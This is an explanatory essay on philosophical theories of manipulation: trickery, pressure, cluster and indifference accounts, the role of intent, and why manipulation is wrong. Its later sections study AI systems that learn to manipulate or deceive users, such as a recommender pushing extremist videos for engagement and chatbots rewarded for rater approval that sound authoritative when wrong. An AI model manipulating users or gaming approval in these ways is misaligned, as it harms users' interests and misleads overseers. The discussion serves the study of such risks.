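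What an observer has to find out depends heavily on the standard. With an objective standard, we could judge the poisoning scare largely by testing the water. With Noggle's, we would need to know what the man believed, and cases involving emotions require us to know even more. If Smith makes Jones very angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his words to have. Noggle admits that we can seldom be sure of all this with a stranger. He would rather encourage people to examine their own intentions than set up a system of blame or punishment.

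### Pressure

The trickery account does not easily cover the nagging teenager, who doesn't need to plant any false belief or unsuitable emotion in the parent. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Taylor, who hates drinking but has found a cheap room in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He joins in because he feels he must to keep his place. He may be right about that, and nobody needs to have tricked him.

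Faden, Beauchamp and King count a similar kind of case as manipulation. A physician makes it clear to a patient that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. She hasn't persuaded him, and she hasn't coerced him either, because he could refuse, though it would be awkward.

Such cases suggest a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at the bottom, coercion at the top and manipulation in between. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that an attempt to influence someone becomes manipulative when its main purpose shifts from convincing the person in good faith to engineering agreement by pressure. It becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

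Hardly anyone has offered pressure as a complete definition of manipulation. It would fail as one, since Iago manipulates Othello mainly by deceiving him. Faden and Beauchamp recognise more than one category of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most other writers who describe manipulation as pressure also claim only that *some* manipulation consists of it. Their view is best understood as saying that non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation, which leaves room for other kinds.

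Even that may be too strong. Barnhill imagines two shoppers grabbing the same coat at a clearance sale. One glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't believe the threat but feels intimidated and lets go. The pressure isn't coercive, but Barnhill would call it intimidation rather than manipulation, because the first shopper simply overpowers the other's will.

The scale is also unreliable. In *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of a book on manipulation, Cohen (2025) compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who likes to toy with people and offers you a million dollars for them. Many people would find the million dollars harder to resist than the threat. Yet we normally call the threat coercion and would call the offer manipulation, if anything. The kind of pressure evidently matters as well as the amount.

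### Attempts to unite the two

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure is the simplest way to cover both Iago and the teenager. Joel Rudinow proposed something like this in 1978. His final definition keeps deception but narrows pressure to playing on a supposed weakness, because he thought pressure was manipulative only when that weakness would supposedly leave the target unable to resist. In his example, which Barnhill retells, a husband is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife sets out to seduce him into staying. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she cheerfully admits it.

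A definition that joins two conditions with "or" can be made to fit almost any set of examples, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for all of them. Klenk adds that nobody has yet given a proper analysis of "pressuring", so half of the definition remains unclear. "Manipulation" may cover two unrelated things, but most philosophers would want to look for a connection before accepting that.

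Patricia Greenspan links trickery and pressure by suggesting that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion, without fitting squarely into either category. Manipulators do often combine the two, for example by exaggerating how much a person's friends will disapprove of a choice. But a definition that required both would exclude cases that involve only one. Friends who pressure someone to smoke may be completely honest about how they will react if he refuses, and misdirection like a magician's puts no pressure on anyone.

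Noggle's more recent theory is that trickery and pressure both work by getting the target to make a mistake. He proposed it in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and defended it at length in a 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*. The mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state in the case of trickery, and akrasia (acting against one's better judgment) in the case of pressure.

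Suppose the teenager's phone costs $800, the parent thinks buying it would be a waste, and a quiet week would be worth about $100 to the parent. Buying the phone would become sensible if the teenager offered to do $900 worth of housework, or could impose a penalty worth more than $800 for refusing. The first would be a bargain, and the second might well be coercion. Avoiding the nagging is worth far less than either amount. If the parent gives in on the third evening, it is because the immediate discomfort of another request has outweighed a judgment the parent still holds. People often give in to pressure this way, which makes nagging look a lot like Satan's temptation of Christ.

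But people sometimes give in for good reasons. Suppose the parent was going to buy the phone in two months anyway. Buying it now costs almost nothing extra and will save the household two months of arguments. The parent thinks this over calmly and decides to buy the phone. That decision involves no akrasia and no other obvious mistake.

Noggle could say that this parent has made a kind of bargain and the teenager hasn't manipulated anyone. But the teenager has behaved in exactly the same way in both versions. Noggle could reply that manipulation depends on what the teenager was trying to do, so someone hoping to make the parent crack is a manipulator even if the parent makes a sensible decision. However, most teenagers in this position just want the phone, and don't care whether the parent cracks or makes a sensible decision.

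Cohen makes the same objection with an example that also appears in Barnhill's draft. A couple are discussing whether to take the family camping. The partner in favour calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other partner correctly judges that going would be better than disappointing them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation by pressure, and that giving in was wise. In his view, a healthy social life requires people to yield to pressure fairly often, partly because others may see something they have missed.

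Barnhill also calls the camping trip manipulation, but she classes it as manipulation of a situation and excludes it from her definition, since the partner changed the options until going really was the best one. Noggle could treat the sensible parent's case the same way. That is probably his best reply, but it would split nagging into two kinds of manipulation, depending on whether the parent loses resolve or calculates that giving in is best, and he introduced the theory to bring different forms of manipulation together. Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people.

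Klenk proposes to define manipulation by the influencer's carelessness about reasons. He thinks looking for an induced mistake is misguided. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants students to eat salad, and if they choose it for a poor reason, that is only a side effect.

### Doing without a definition

Given these counterexamples, "manipulation" may have no definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word shows "combinatorial vagueness". Various conditions help determine whether an influence is manipulative, but none is necessary or sufficient, and we can't say exactly which combinations are enough. In Barnhill's summary, Ackerman's list has sixteen entries, including shrewdness, deviousness, ulterior motives, playing on non-rational impulses, leaving out information, and making it awkward to say no. Barnhill finds this view tempting, though she offers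 her own definition.

Cohen points out that whether we judge something to be manipulation can depend on details that no definition mentions. In his example, David hopes that Dina will go to a party and bring a friend whom he likes, so he tells her, truthfully, that she could make useful professional contacts there. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked David whether to go, but he thinks David did manipulate her if he sought her out to tell her, knowing that she is attracted to him. The advice is equally good and the ulterior motive is the same in both versions.

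In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, a later chapter of the book, Cohen therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept. A cluster concept comes with a set of criteria, none of them strictly required, and the more of them a case meets, the closer it is to a typical example. He lists ten criteria. Applied to Iago and the teenager, they come out roughly like this:

| Cohen's criterion | Iago | The nagging teenager |
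|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | To work on Othello like a device | To wear the parent down |
| Intensity of intention | Very high | High |
| Getting into the target's head | Yes, with great skill | A little |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | Jealousy | Tiredness |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Yes | Only if the parent cracks |
| Lack of transparency | Yes | No |
| Effect on the target | Catastrophic | An unwanted expense |
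| For the influencer's own sake | Yes | Yes |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | Yes | No |
| Low expectation of such influence | Yes, from a trusted friend | No, parents expect it |

Iago meets every criterion and the teenager meets several, which matches the common feeling that nagging is manipulation but not a perfect example of it. A definition that requires concealment, or a mistake, doesn't allow for such degrees, so each case either counts as manipulation or doesn't.

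Cohen thinks a metaphor unites the items on the list. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, he argues that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a machine. As features of the influence gradually change, we reach a point where we start to see it that way. The metaphor helps explain why Cohen doesn't count every lie as manipulation. When a grumpy man tells a stranger that he has no idea where the market is, just to avoid a conversation, he deceives the stranger. But he hasn't thought about how the stranger's mind works and has no plan to use the stranger for anything, so he isn't operating him like a machine.

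Cohen's theory can accommodate nearly every example in the literature, but this flexibility makes it hard to test, because a surprising case can always count as a less typical one. The theory also gives little help with borderline cases. If manipulation is something we perceive, we need to know whose perception counts when people see the same conversation differently. Successful manipulators keep their targets from noticing the manipulation, so the perception that counts would presumably have to be that of someone who knew the facts.

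The argument between Noggle and Cohen continues. *Manipulation: A Debate* (2026), by Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies, introduces an exchange for the *Journal of Practical Ethics* in which each philosopher presents his theory and answers the other's. Noggle's contribution is *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*. The editors planned a further issue for March 2027, with comments by four other authors.

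In a 2022 chapter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can identify the feature of an influence that led someone to complain of manipulation, and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. With the homeowner's cookies, for example, we can ask whether sellers may use smells to affect what buyers will pay, whatever we call it. Sunstein likewise thinks the law can manage with an approximate definition.

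Judging each feature of a message separately can miss complaints about a combination of features. A friend who flatters you, chooses a moment when you are tired and has something to gain may have done nothing objectionable in any one of these respects. Even so, this approach seems the most useful for judging real messages, because people who disagree about definitions can still agree that a deadline was false or that a speaker concealed who was paying him.

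### Detecting something that comes in degrees

If Cohen is right, there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. A person or program that sorts messages into "manipulative" and "not manipulative" has to choose a cut-off on a continuum, and a different cut-off could be just as defensible. This affects how we should read studies in which people label conversations. For instance, the moderate agreement among the five students in *SELF-PERCEPT* may partly reflect careless or confused labelling, but some of the conversations may also have been borderline cases on which well-informed people would disagree.

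Detection could instead mean estimating how close a message comes to a clear case of manipulation, or reporting which objectionable features it has. Either would be more informative than a yes or no. As with the recording of the surgeon, though, the words alone would seldom be enough, because most of Cohen's criteria concern the influencer's intentions and plans, or the target's weaknesses and what happened to the target.

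An investigator may therefore be uncertain either because facts are missing or because it is unclear what counts as manipulation. Suppose a chatbot tells a user three times in one conversation that voter registration closes at midnight. The investigator may not know whether the deadline is real, or whether the operator told the chatbot to create urgency only for supporters of one party. Access to the electoral calendar and the system prompt could answer those questions. But suppose the deadline is real, the chatbot reminds everyone equally, and its operator openly says that repetition gets more people to register. Two investigators who know all this could still disagree about whether three reminders amount to manipulation, and looking further inside the system would not resolve their disagreement.

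## Whether manipulation requires intent

Most of the definitions so far mention what the influencer intends. Under Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator must be trying to lead someone astray, and Susser and colleagues count only intentional influence. But "intent" can mean several things. A person can intend to get someone to do something, or intend to use a method that misleads them or wears them down, and can be more or less aware of either intention. The nagging teenager intends to get a phone, but may never have thought about why nagging works.

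### Recklessness and unconscious aims

The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something, "together with recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She adds that manipulators need not be aware of this aim.

Suppose a charity's fundraiser tells whichever stories bring in the most money and never asks whether they give a fair picture. The fundraiser isn't trying to mislead anyone, so this isn't manipulation on Noggle's definition. It is manipulation on Baron's, which seems closer to how people use the word. Noggle could appeal to his comparison with lying, since someone who repeats rumours without checking them is reckless but not a liar. However, people who call someone manipulative are usually complaining about how that person treats others, and donors who learned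 how the fundraiser chose the stories would have reason to make that complaint.

In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. In Manne's telling, the gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend that. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

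Someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan is manipulative. But if she sent ordinary presents to relatives who visited often, and a cousin's presents became ordinary once he started calling, generosity would be a poor explanation of her spending. We would conclude that she has an aim she doesn't recognise. Her case is therefore evidence that manipulators can be unaware of their aims, but not that someone can manipulate without having one.

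Young children sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions, which is a problem for any theory that requires such intentions. The Encyclopedia entry raises the same problem about adults for whom manipulation is a habit or part of a personality disorder. It would be odd to say that these people cannot manipulate anyone, even if age or illness makes them less blameworthy. A toddler who has learned that crying brings a biscuit can repeat what worked without having any view about what goes on in adults' minds. The engagement algorithm works in roughly the same way when it settles on a notification that makes users anxious.

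### The indifference view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation by what the influencer lacks. On his indifference view, an influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. It is directed at a particular effect on someone.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to that person does not explain the choice of method.

The first condition excludes accidents, but Klenk allows a function to take the place of an intention, so nobody has to have intended the effect. For example, a subscription designed to be easy to start and very hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, whether or not any particular person at the company meant it to.

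The second condition depends on what counts as revealing reasons. In his paper on interpersonal manipulation, Klenk says a method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise their reasons and act on them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as can arguments. A health agency that chose the photograph on the cigarette packet to help smokers appreciate a real danger would not be manipulating them.

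The same paper suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons. A doctor who shows a patient a scan to explain a tumour would try something else if the patient couldn't understand the scan. The surgeon who says "90% survive" only because it produces consent would keep saying it even if it revealed no reasons. But the test doesn't work well for one of Klenk's own examples, in which you can communicate with Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Every available method reveals reasons, yet Klenk thinks you could still manipulate Spock. He adds another condition to cover this case, but his later wording seems simpler. If you sent the proofs only because they would get Spock to do what you wanted, the aim of revealing reasons does not explain your choice.

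Klenk's view is close to Gorin's, but it concerns only the method of influence. Klenk imagines a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. For Klenk, the marketer can avoid manipulating people without caring whether buying the medicine would be good for everyone who walks past, as long as the poster is there to show people the reasons for buying it.

The view is attractive partly because it covers Iago, the teenager and the well-meaning cafeteria manager with a single criterion: none of them chooses a method in order to reveal reasons. It also covers people who don't care whether they deceive anyone. Klenk's example is a fraudster who uses generative AI to write a distressing message. The fraudster wants money, and would presumably be just as happy if the victim paid for some other reason. People who share fake news may mainly want to show which group they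 belong to. An investigator who accepts this view does not have to prove that such people wanted anyone to believe something false.

In earlier work, Klenk called this attitude "carelessness", but he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan carefully. Iago, for example, plans carefully but doesn't care whether Othello has good reason to be jealous.

The main risk is that the definition covers too much. Suppose a hairdresser makes small talk about holidays to relax a nervous customer, and a café owner puts flowers on the tables so that people will stay and order cake. Each wants a particular effect, and neither chose their method in order to reveal reasons. Strictly applied, the definition makes both manipulators. Klenk accepts results like this, writing that lovers, parents and "bantering friends" can all manipulate one another, often without doing anything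 wrong. In his view, context affects whether an act of manipulation is wrong, but not whether the act counts as manipulation.

That reply is consistent, but a definition that counts the flowers as manipulation is too broad, much as the leftover definition was when it included harmless compliments. Klenk could limit his view to situations where people expect others to give them reasons, as some writers do for deception, but he doubts that this is necessary for identifying manipulation.

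Language models make the problem worse, and Klenk says one challenge for his view is to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. Suppose a chatbot explains compound interest clearly and accurately because its training rewarded answers that people rated highly. If people gave high ratings to explanations that helped them understand, the chatbot produces such explanations partly because they reveal reasons. But if people gave high ratings to anything that sounded confident, that is not why the chatbot produces them, and its accurate explanation would count as manipulative when it was meant to influence the user's choice of savings account. Two chatbots could therefore give identical answers with the same aim, and only one would count as manipulative, because of how people had rated earlier answers.

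### Influence that nobody intended

Pepp and three other philosophers discuss an example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of a longer paper. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. It measures interest by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows American users of all kinds far-right videos that urge insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some users sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this.

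If manipulation did not require any state of mind, too many things would count as manipulation, as Pepp and colleagues show. In their example, Daniel is three months sober and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reasoning, but hasn't manipulated him.

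They therefore add that a feature is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in this way is part of the reason it exists. Daniel's reaction is no part of the reason the stranger looks the way they do, whereas the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. This condition handles Daniel's case well, but the account still refers to bypassing people's rational decision-making, and it is too narrow if we take that literally.

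Another option is to insist on intent and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many people are likely to dislike both this answer and the claim that manipulation requires no particular state of mind. But this answer is less strange than it sounds, because people who accept it can still agree that the algorithm harms users and that the company should change it. Similarly, a faulty map that sends drivers into a river isn't lying to them, but its publisher still has to correct it.

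One compromise is that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but machines can manipulate in a looser sense. The Encyclopedia entry attributes this position to Pepp and colleagues, and reports that Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. In the Cardiff University article, though, Pepp and colleagues go further and deny that calling an algorithm manipulative is metaphorical or imprecise. The compromise avoids a dispute about a word, but a regulator enforcing a ban on manipulation would still have to decide whether the ban covered the looser sense.

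Klenk believes that carelessness about reasons could also be enough for manipulation. The function of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is to keep people watching, and it selects videos without regard to whether they reveal any reason to watch them. On his view this is manipulation in the ordinary sense, whatever the designers intended.

On the remaining view, an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways, even if the designer did not intend that influence. This fits an engineer who ignored warnings about extreme videos. But if the engineer had tested the algorithm thoroughly and been unlucky, users would see the same videos, and on this view nobody would have manipulated them. The designer's negligence therefore seems more useful for deciding who is to blame than for deciding whether users were manipulated.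 Pepp and colleagues separate these two questions by calling the algorithm the manipulator and saying that companies have a duty to take precautions before releasing it.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the target instead, arguing that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. If Iago had been a cyborg with no real intentions, Othello would have been just as much a victim. On this account, people can be manipulated by a machine whether or not it has a mind. But applying the account to the Instagram users requires deciding whether they suffered an injustice, and people who disagree about whether the algorithm manipulated them will probably disagree about that too.

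### How training can reward manipulation

The Instagram story is invented, but the process it describes is realistic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways systems could learn to manipulate people without anyone asking them to.

A language model learns partly by imitating human writing, which includes novels and other texts full of manipulative characters. These are hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. A system that learns from clicks or viewing time may learn to get people started on a long video series, since people who have spent three hours on something are reluctant to stop. If developers reward a chatbot for answers that human raters approve of, any way of winning approval can earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues mention a suggestion that chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong because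 that tone misled raters.

To compare possible definitions of manipulation by AI, they use four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions to the things they affect, and from those things to the reward. Suppose today's video affects a user's mood, which affects how long the user watches tomorrow. If the reward counts tomorrow's viewing, a path runs from the decision through the user's mood to the reward, so the system has an incentive to change that mood. Rewarding results over a longer period creates more opportunities to increase reward by changing the user, because some changes, such as addiction, might take a hundred videos to produce.

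An incentive to manipulate does not prove that a system is manipulating anyone, since the system may have had too little data or training to act on it. An incentive is also not strictly necessary, since a system that produced random output could, with extremely low probability, behave exactly as a skilled manipulator would.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad, because it would include something a system tried only once while experimenting. They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They are not claiming that the system has a mind, and they stress that its designers remain responsible for its safety. But there is no agreed way to measure a system's intent, which is a problem for outside investigators in particular.

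**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because they class open influence as persuasion if people meaningfully agree to it and as coercion if they don't. The nagged parent is again a counterexample. It is also unclear what people would have to be unaware of, which could be how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that the system exists.

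To say that a recommender harmed someone, we need to know how that person would have fared without it. "Without it" could mean random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all. People's opinions also change for ordinary reasons, and deciding which changes are harmful involves political judgments. Some researchers avoid these judgments by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a program that arranges maths exercises so that students learn more.

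Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition, but their four dimensions help locate disagreements. In the Instagram story, the incentive is clear, and many users would not know why they were seeing the videos. The algorithm would have intended the result, in this thin sense, if it had in some way modelled its effect on viewers, but not if it had merely found that certain videos scored well.

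### Judging a statement by its effects

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes a definition that does not refer to the mental states of a system or its designers. It is controversial whether language models have beliefs and intentions, and hard to tell which ones a particular model has. We cannot always rely on the intentions of the model's users instead, because a campaign might send thousands of misleading AI-written text messages without anyone on its staff knowing or wanting this. A system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is also dangerous regardless of its internal states.

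On this definition, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move people's behaviour away from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". People are in semi-ideal conditions if they have seen all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and have had enough time to think about it. Suppose you would otherwise choose option A, and a chatbot's statement tends to make you choose B. The statement is manipulative if, under semi-ideal conditions, you would think B was a worse choice than A for you in your actual circumstances.

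The last few words matter because people lose some of their reasons when they become well informed. If you know little about two pension plans, you may have good reason to read more before choosing. Your informed self has already done that reading, so the question is what your informed self would advise you to do, not what your informed self would do.

The definition of deception is similar but concerns beliefs. Suppose you think a new bridge has a 30% chance of opening on time, and would say 60% after reviewing the evidence. A statement that lowers your estimate to 20% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 95%, because each leaves you further from 60% than you were.

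The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because they don't guarantee that people will believe the information, draw the right conclusions from it or reason well. Tarsney wants conditions that we could roughly create in practice, so that we could find out by experiment what people conclude. A more demanding standard would require developers or regulators to decide what is rational or good for people, which might lead them to approve of a system that exaggerated the benefits of exercise for users' own good.

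The definition gives strange results for simple errors. Suppose a chatbot says a museum opens at ten when it opens at nine, and a tourist who wanted to arrive early goes an hour later than she would have liked. The statement moved her away from the choice she would endorse, so it is manipulative under the definition, though most people would call it a mistake. If she had planned to go in the afternoon anyway, the same statement would be deceptive about the opening hours but not manipulative with respect to the visit.

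Tarsney proposes a strict standard for AI rather than describing ordinary usage, and accepts that it may cover conduct we would not call manipulative in a human. This is a reasonable standard for protecting users, since the tourist loses her hour either way. But anyone trying to fix the chatbot would want to know whether it had out-of-date information or had learned to say whatever keeps people talking, because better information would solve only the first problem.

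The definition also misses some apparent manipulation. Suppose a chatbot shames a user into going for a run, using only true statements, and she would endorse the run under semi-ideal conditions. The chatbot has neither deceived nor manipulated her on this definition, but it probably has manipulated her on the indifference view. Similarly, the surgeon who says "90% survive" only to get consent would not count as manipulating the patient if the patient would have endorsed the operation after studying all the evidence.

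Another difficulty is that informed people may choose differently. Suppose two patients with the same illness read the same AI-written summary, which emphasises survival, and both change their minds and choose surgery. After studying all the evidence, one would endorse surgery because she wants to live as long as possible, while the other would refuse it because he cares more about avoiding months of pain. The same words would then be manipulative for him but not for her. This may be the right result for a conversation with one person, but a message to a million people could not be judged manipulative or not as a whole. We could only count the people it led away from choices they would endorse.

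Applying the definition requires comparing what people choose before seeing a statement, what they choose afterwards, and what they endorse after studying the matter. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and therefore suggests having other AI systems do much of the checking, supported by disclosure rules.

Tarsney also criticises an earlier definition, on which a system manipulates if it acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. A system could consistently push people in one direction even if its behaviour as a whole didn't look like the pursuit of any coherent goal. This is a good reason to measure effects as well as look for goals, but the museum example suggests that effects alone cannot distinguish manipulation from error.

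### Propaganda with no single author

Yoldaş, in *When Does Influence Become Manipulation?*, argues that computational propaganda is a problem for both intent-based and process-based accounts of manipulation. Computational propaganda is the deliberate spreading of misleading information on social media through a combination of algorithms, automation and human choices. Intent-based accounts identify manipulation by hidden motives or by one person deceiving another, but computational propaganda need not involve lying or an identifiable author. Process-based accounts identify manipulation by whether an influence bypasses people's reasoning, but algorithmic targeting can affect what people notice and think about without clearly bypassing their reasoning or fully engaging it.

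The argument about processes seems right, and it also applies to a lot of older advertising. The argument about intent needs a qualification. If somebody is spreading misleading information on purpose, intent is still present. More often, intent is divided among several people. Suppose a consultant tells a language model to write messages that will raise turnout for one party, and a platform's algorithm selects who sees them. The consultant wants votes but never reads the messages, while the platform's engineers want engagement and have never heard of the consultant. If a message frightens an elderly man with a false story, nobody may have intended to frighten or deceive him.

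Yoldaş recommends thinking of manipulation as "intentional but careless influence", and wants philosophers to pay more attention to how platforms work and make money. This description fits the consultant, who meant to influence voters and took no care over how the model did it. It fits the engineers less well, because they didn't intend to influence anyone's vote. We could call their algorithm's contribution manipulative too only if we accepted a function in place of an intention, as Klenk does.

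## Why manipulation is wrong, and when it is not

An investigator who has shown that an influence was manipulative still has to decide whether it was wrong. Few philosophers settle both questions at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion, much as "murder" means wrongful killing. Allen Wood argues that moral argument should identify objective facts that give us reason to condemn or approve of something, and that words like "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to such facts.

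Wood's argument allows some definitions that are connected to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a definition can refer to a feature such as deception, which we have independent reasons to dislike. Such a definition would explain why "manipulation" is usually a criticism, but leave open whether a particular act of manipulation is wrong.

### Always wrong, or wrong by default

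In another version of the story about Irving and Tonya, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator. She plans to say nothing until it explodes, but he flatters her until she boasts about where she put it.

Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences has to say that Irving should not have done this. Kant notoriously held a similar view about lying, and few philosophers today find either view appealing.

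A more moderate view is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, which means that it always counts morally against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. Here the lives of the people in the city easily do. Alternatively, manipulation may be only *presumptively* wrong, which means that we should assume it is wrong unless something about the situation cancels the presumption, in which case it does not count against the action at all.

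Both views allow Irving to flatter Tonya, but they differ if he could have found the bomb just as quickly by an honest method. He had a moral reason to use that method if manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, but no such reason if Tonya's plan cancels the presumption against manipulation.

Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two. On her view, some manipulation is not wrong at all, such as misdirection in a game or a play that works on the audience's emotions. Where nothing cancels the presumption against manipulation, there is a moral reason not to manipulate, but other reasons sometimes outweigh it. This position seems the most plausible, since a footballer who feints to the left has no reason to regret misleading the defender.

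We can often tell the two kinds of justification apart by asking what the manipulator owes the target afterwards. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, compares breaking a promise to save lives with arresting a hostage taker. The person who received the promise may still deserve an apology. Locking someone up normally wrongs them seriously, but the hostage taker deserves no apology because he has forfeited his right to go free. Parmer thinks a negotiator who manipulates him into surrendering owes him no apology either. A doctor who frightens a stubborn patient into accepting a life-saving drug may have done the right thing on balance, but the patient has forfeited nothing and could reasonably expect her to explain herself.

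### Harm and mistakes

Much manipulation is wrong at least partly because it hurts people. Iago destroys Othello, and manipulative partners can gradually subordinate someone. But in Barnhill's example, a nurse does a patient good by flirting with him until he takes his heart medicine. If harm to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, she would have no moral reason to prefer an honest method. Most people think she does have one, even if they also think she was right to flirt. Harm makes manipulation worse, but hardly any philosopher thinks it fully explains why manipulation is wrong.

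Sunstein offers a subtler argument from welfare. Manipulators replace people's choices with their own, though they usually know less about those people's lives. This is a good reason to distrust well-meant manipulation in general, especially by governments and companies that deal with millions of strangers. The argument is weaker in individual cases, because the manipulator sometimes knows more. The nurse understands the medicine better than her patient does, and if she also knew everything relevant about his life, he would have no complaint on grounds of welfare. Sunstein also thinks manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy.

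Noggle has recently argued that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and mistakes are bad. One worry is that people often experience manipulation, unlike an ordinary mistake, as a violation. If you miss your train because you misread the timetable, you are annoyed with yourself, but if a colleague tricked you into misreading it, you resent the colleague. Noggle could plausibly answer that you resent the colleague for causing the mistake on purpose. But that answer places much of the wrong in how the colleague treated you rather than in the mistake, which is the same in both cases.

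### Autonomy

Many writers say that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, roughly a person's ability to run their own life. Sarah Buss rejected this explanation in 2005, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her argument as a serious threat to it. She argues that manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose and usually depend on it, as Iago does with Othello. She also argues that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation. She thinks manipulation and deception are common and often harmless or even valuable, above all in romance. Two people who are falling in love may hide how eager they are and flatter each other outrageously, and few would prefer a courtship without any of this.

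Defenders of autonomy can reply that being autonomous requires more than making a choice. Suppose a woman wants to save for her old age, and a salesman uses a misleading chart to sell her a worthless pension. She has chosen the pension, but it defeats the purpose she chose it for, so it is reasonable to say she has less control over her life. As for romance, they can say that a kind of manipulation isn't wrongful if people would willingly accept it.

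These replies successfully defend the claim that manipulation can reduce autonomy, but they don't show that the loss of autonomy is what makes manipulation wrong. The woman would lose just as much control over her plans if an honest adviser sold her the same pension by mistake, yet she would have a different complaint, perhaps that the adviser was careless.

Manipulation can also support autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to be protecting a choice she made for herself, but it would still have been better to help her honestly. A defender of the autonomy explanation can say that he reduced her autonomy briefly to increase it overall. This would explain both what was bad about the manipulation and why it was justified overall. However, people who think we should never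 undermine a person's autonomy, even to increase it later, will not accept this defence.

### Using a person as a means

Manipulation may also be wrong because of the manipulator's attitude to the target. Claudia Mills says that manipulators see reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. This suggests that manipulation violates Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends. But Kant had a very intellectual idea of rational people. If respecting people meant treating them as rational in that sense, we might have to give up even harmless emotional appeals.

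Massimo Renzo's version avoids this problem. On his account, manipulators leave people's capacity to act for reasons intact but make it serve the manipulator's ends. In earlier work, Renzo describes a child soldier whose commanders have brainwashed her into believing that members of a minority don't matter morally. She may think hard about how to fight them, but everything she works out serves her commanders. This helps explain why manipulation can feel like a violation, since victims who find out what happened realise that their own thinking was used for someone else's ends.

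Well-meant manipulation is harder for Renzo to explain. Irving, for example, wants Tonya to stay away from her partner for her own sake. Renzo answers that such a manipulator still imposes an end on the target, namely that she achieve her goal. The manipulator cares about her happiness but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

That answer is a little strained. A friend who reasons honestly with Tonya has the same end as Irving, and we wouldn't say the friend imposes it on her. The difference must lie in Irving's method, which denies her a fair chance to assess what he wants her to do. Renzo would then need to say which methods deny people that chance. His definition of manipulation gives an answer, but it depends on what reasons people really have, which is often what is in dispute.

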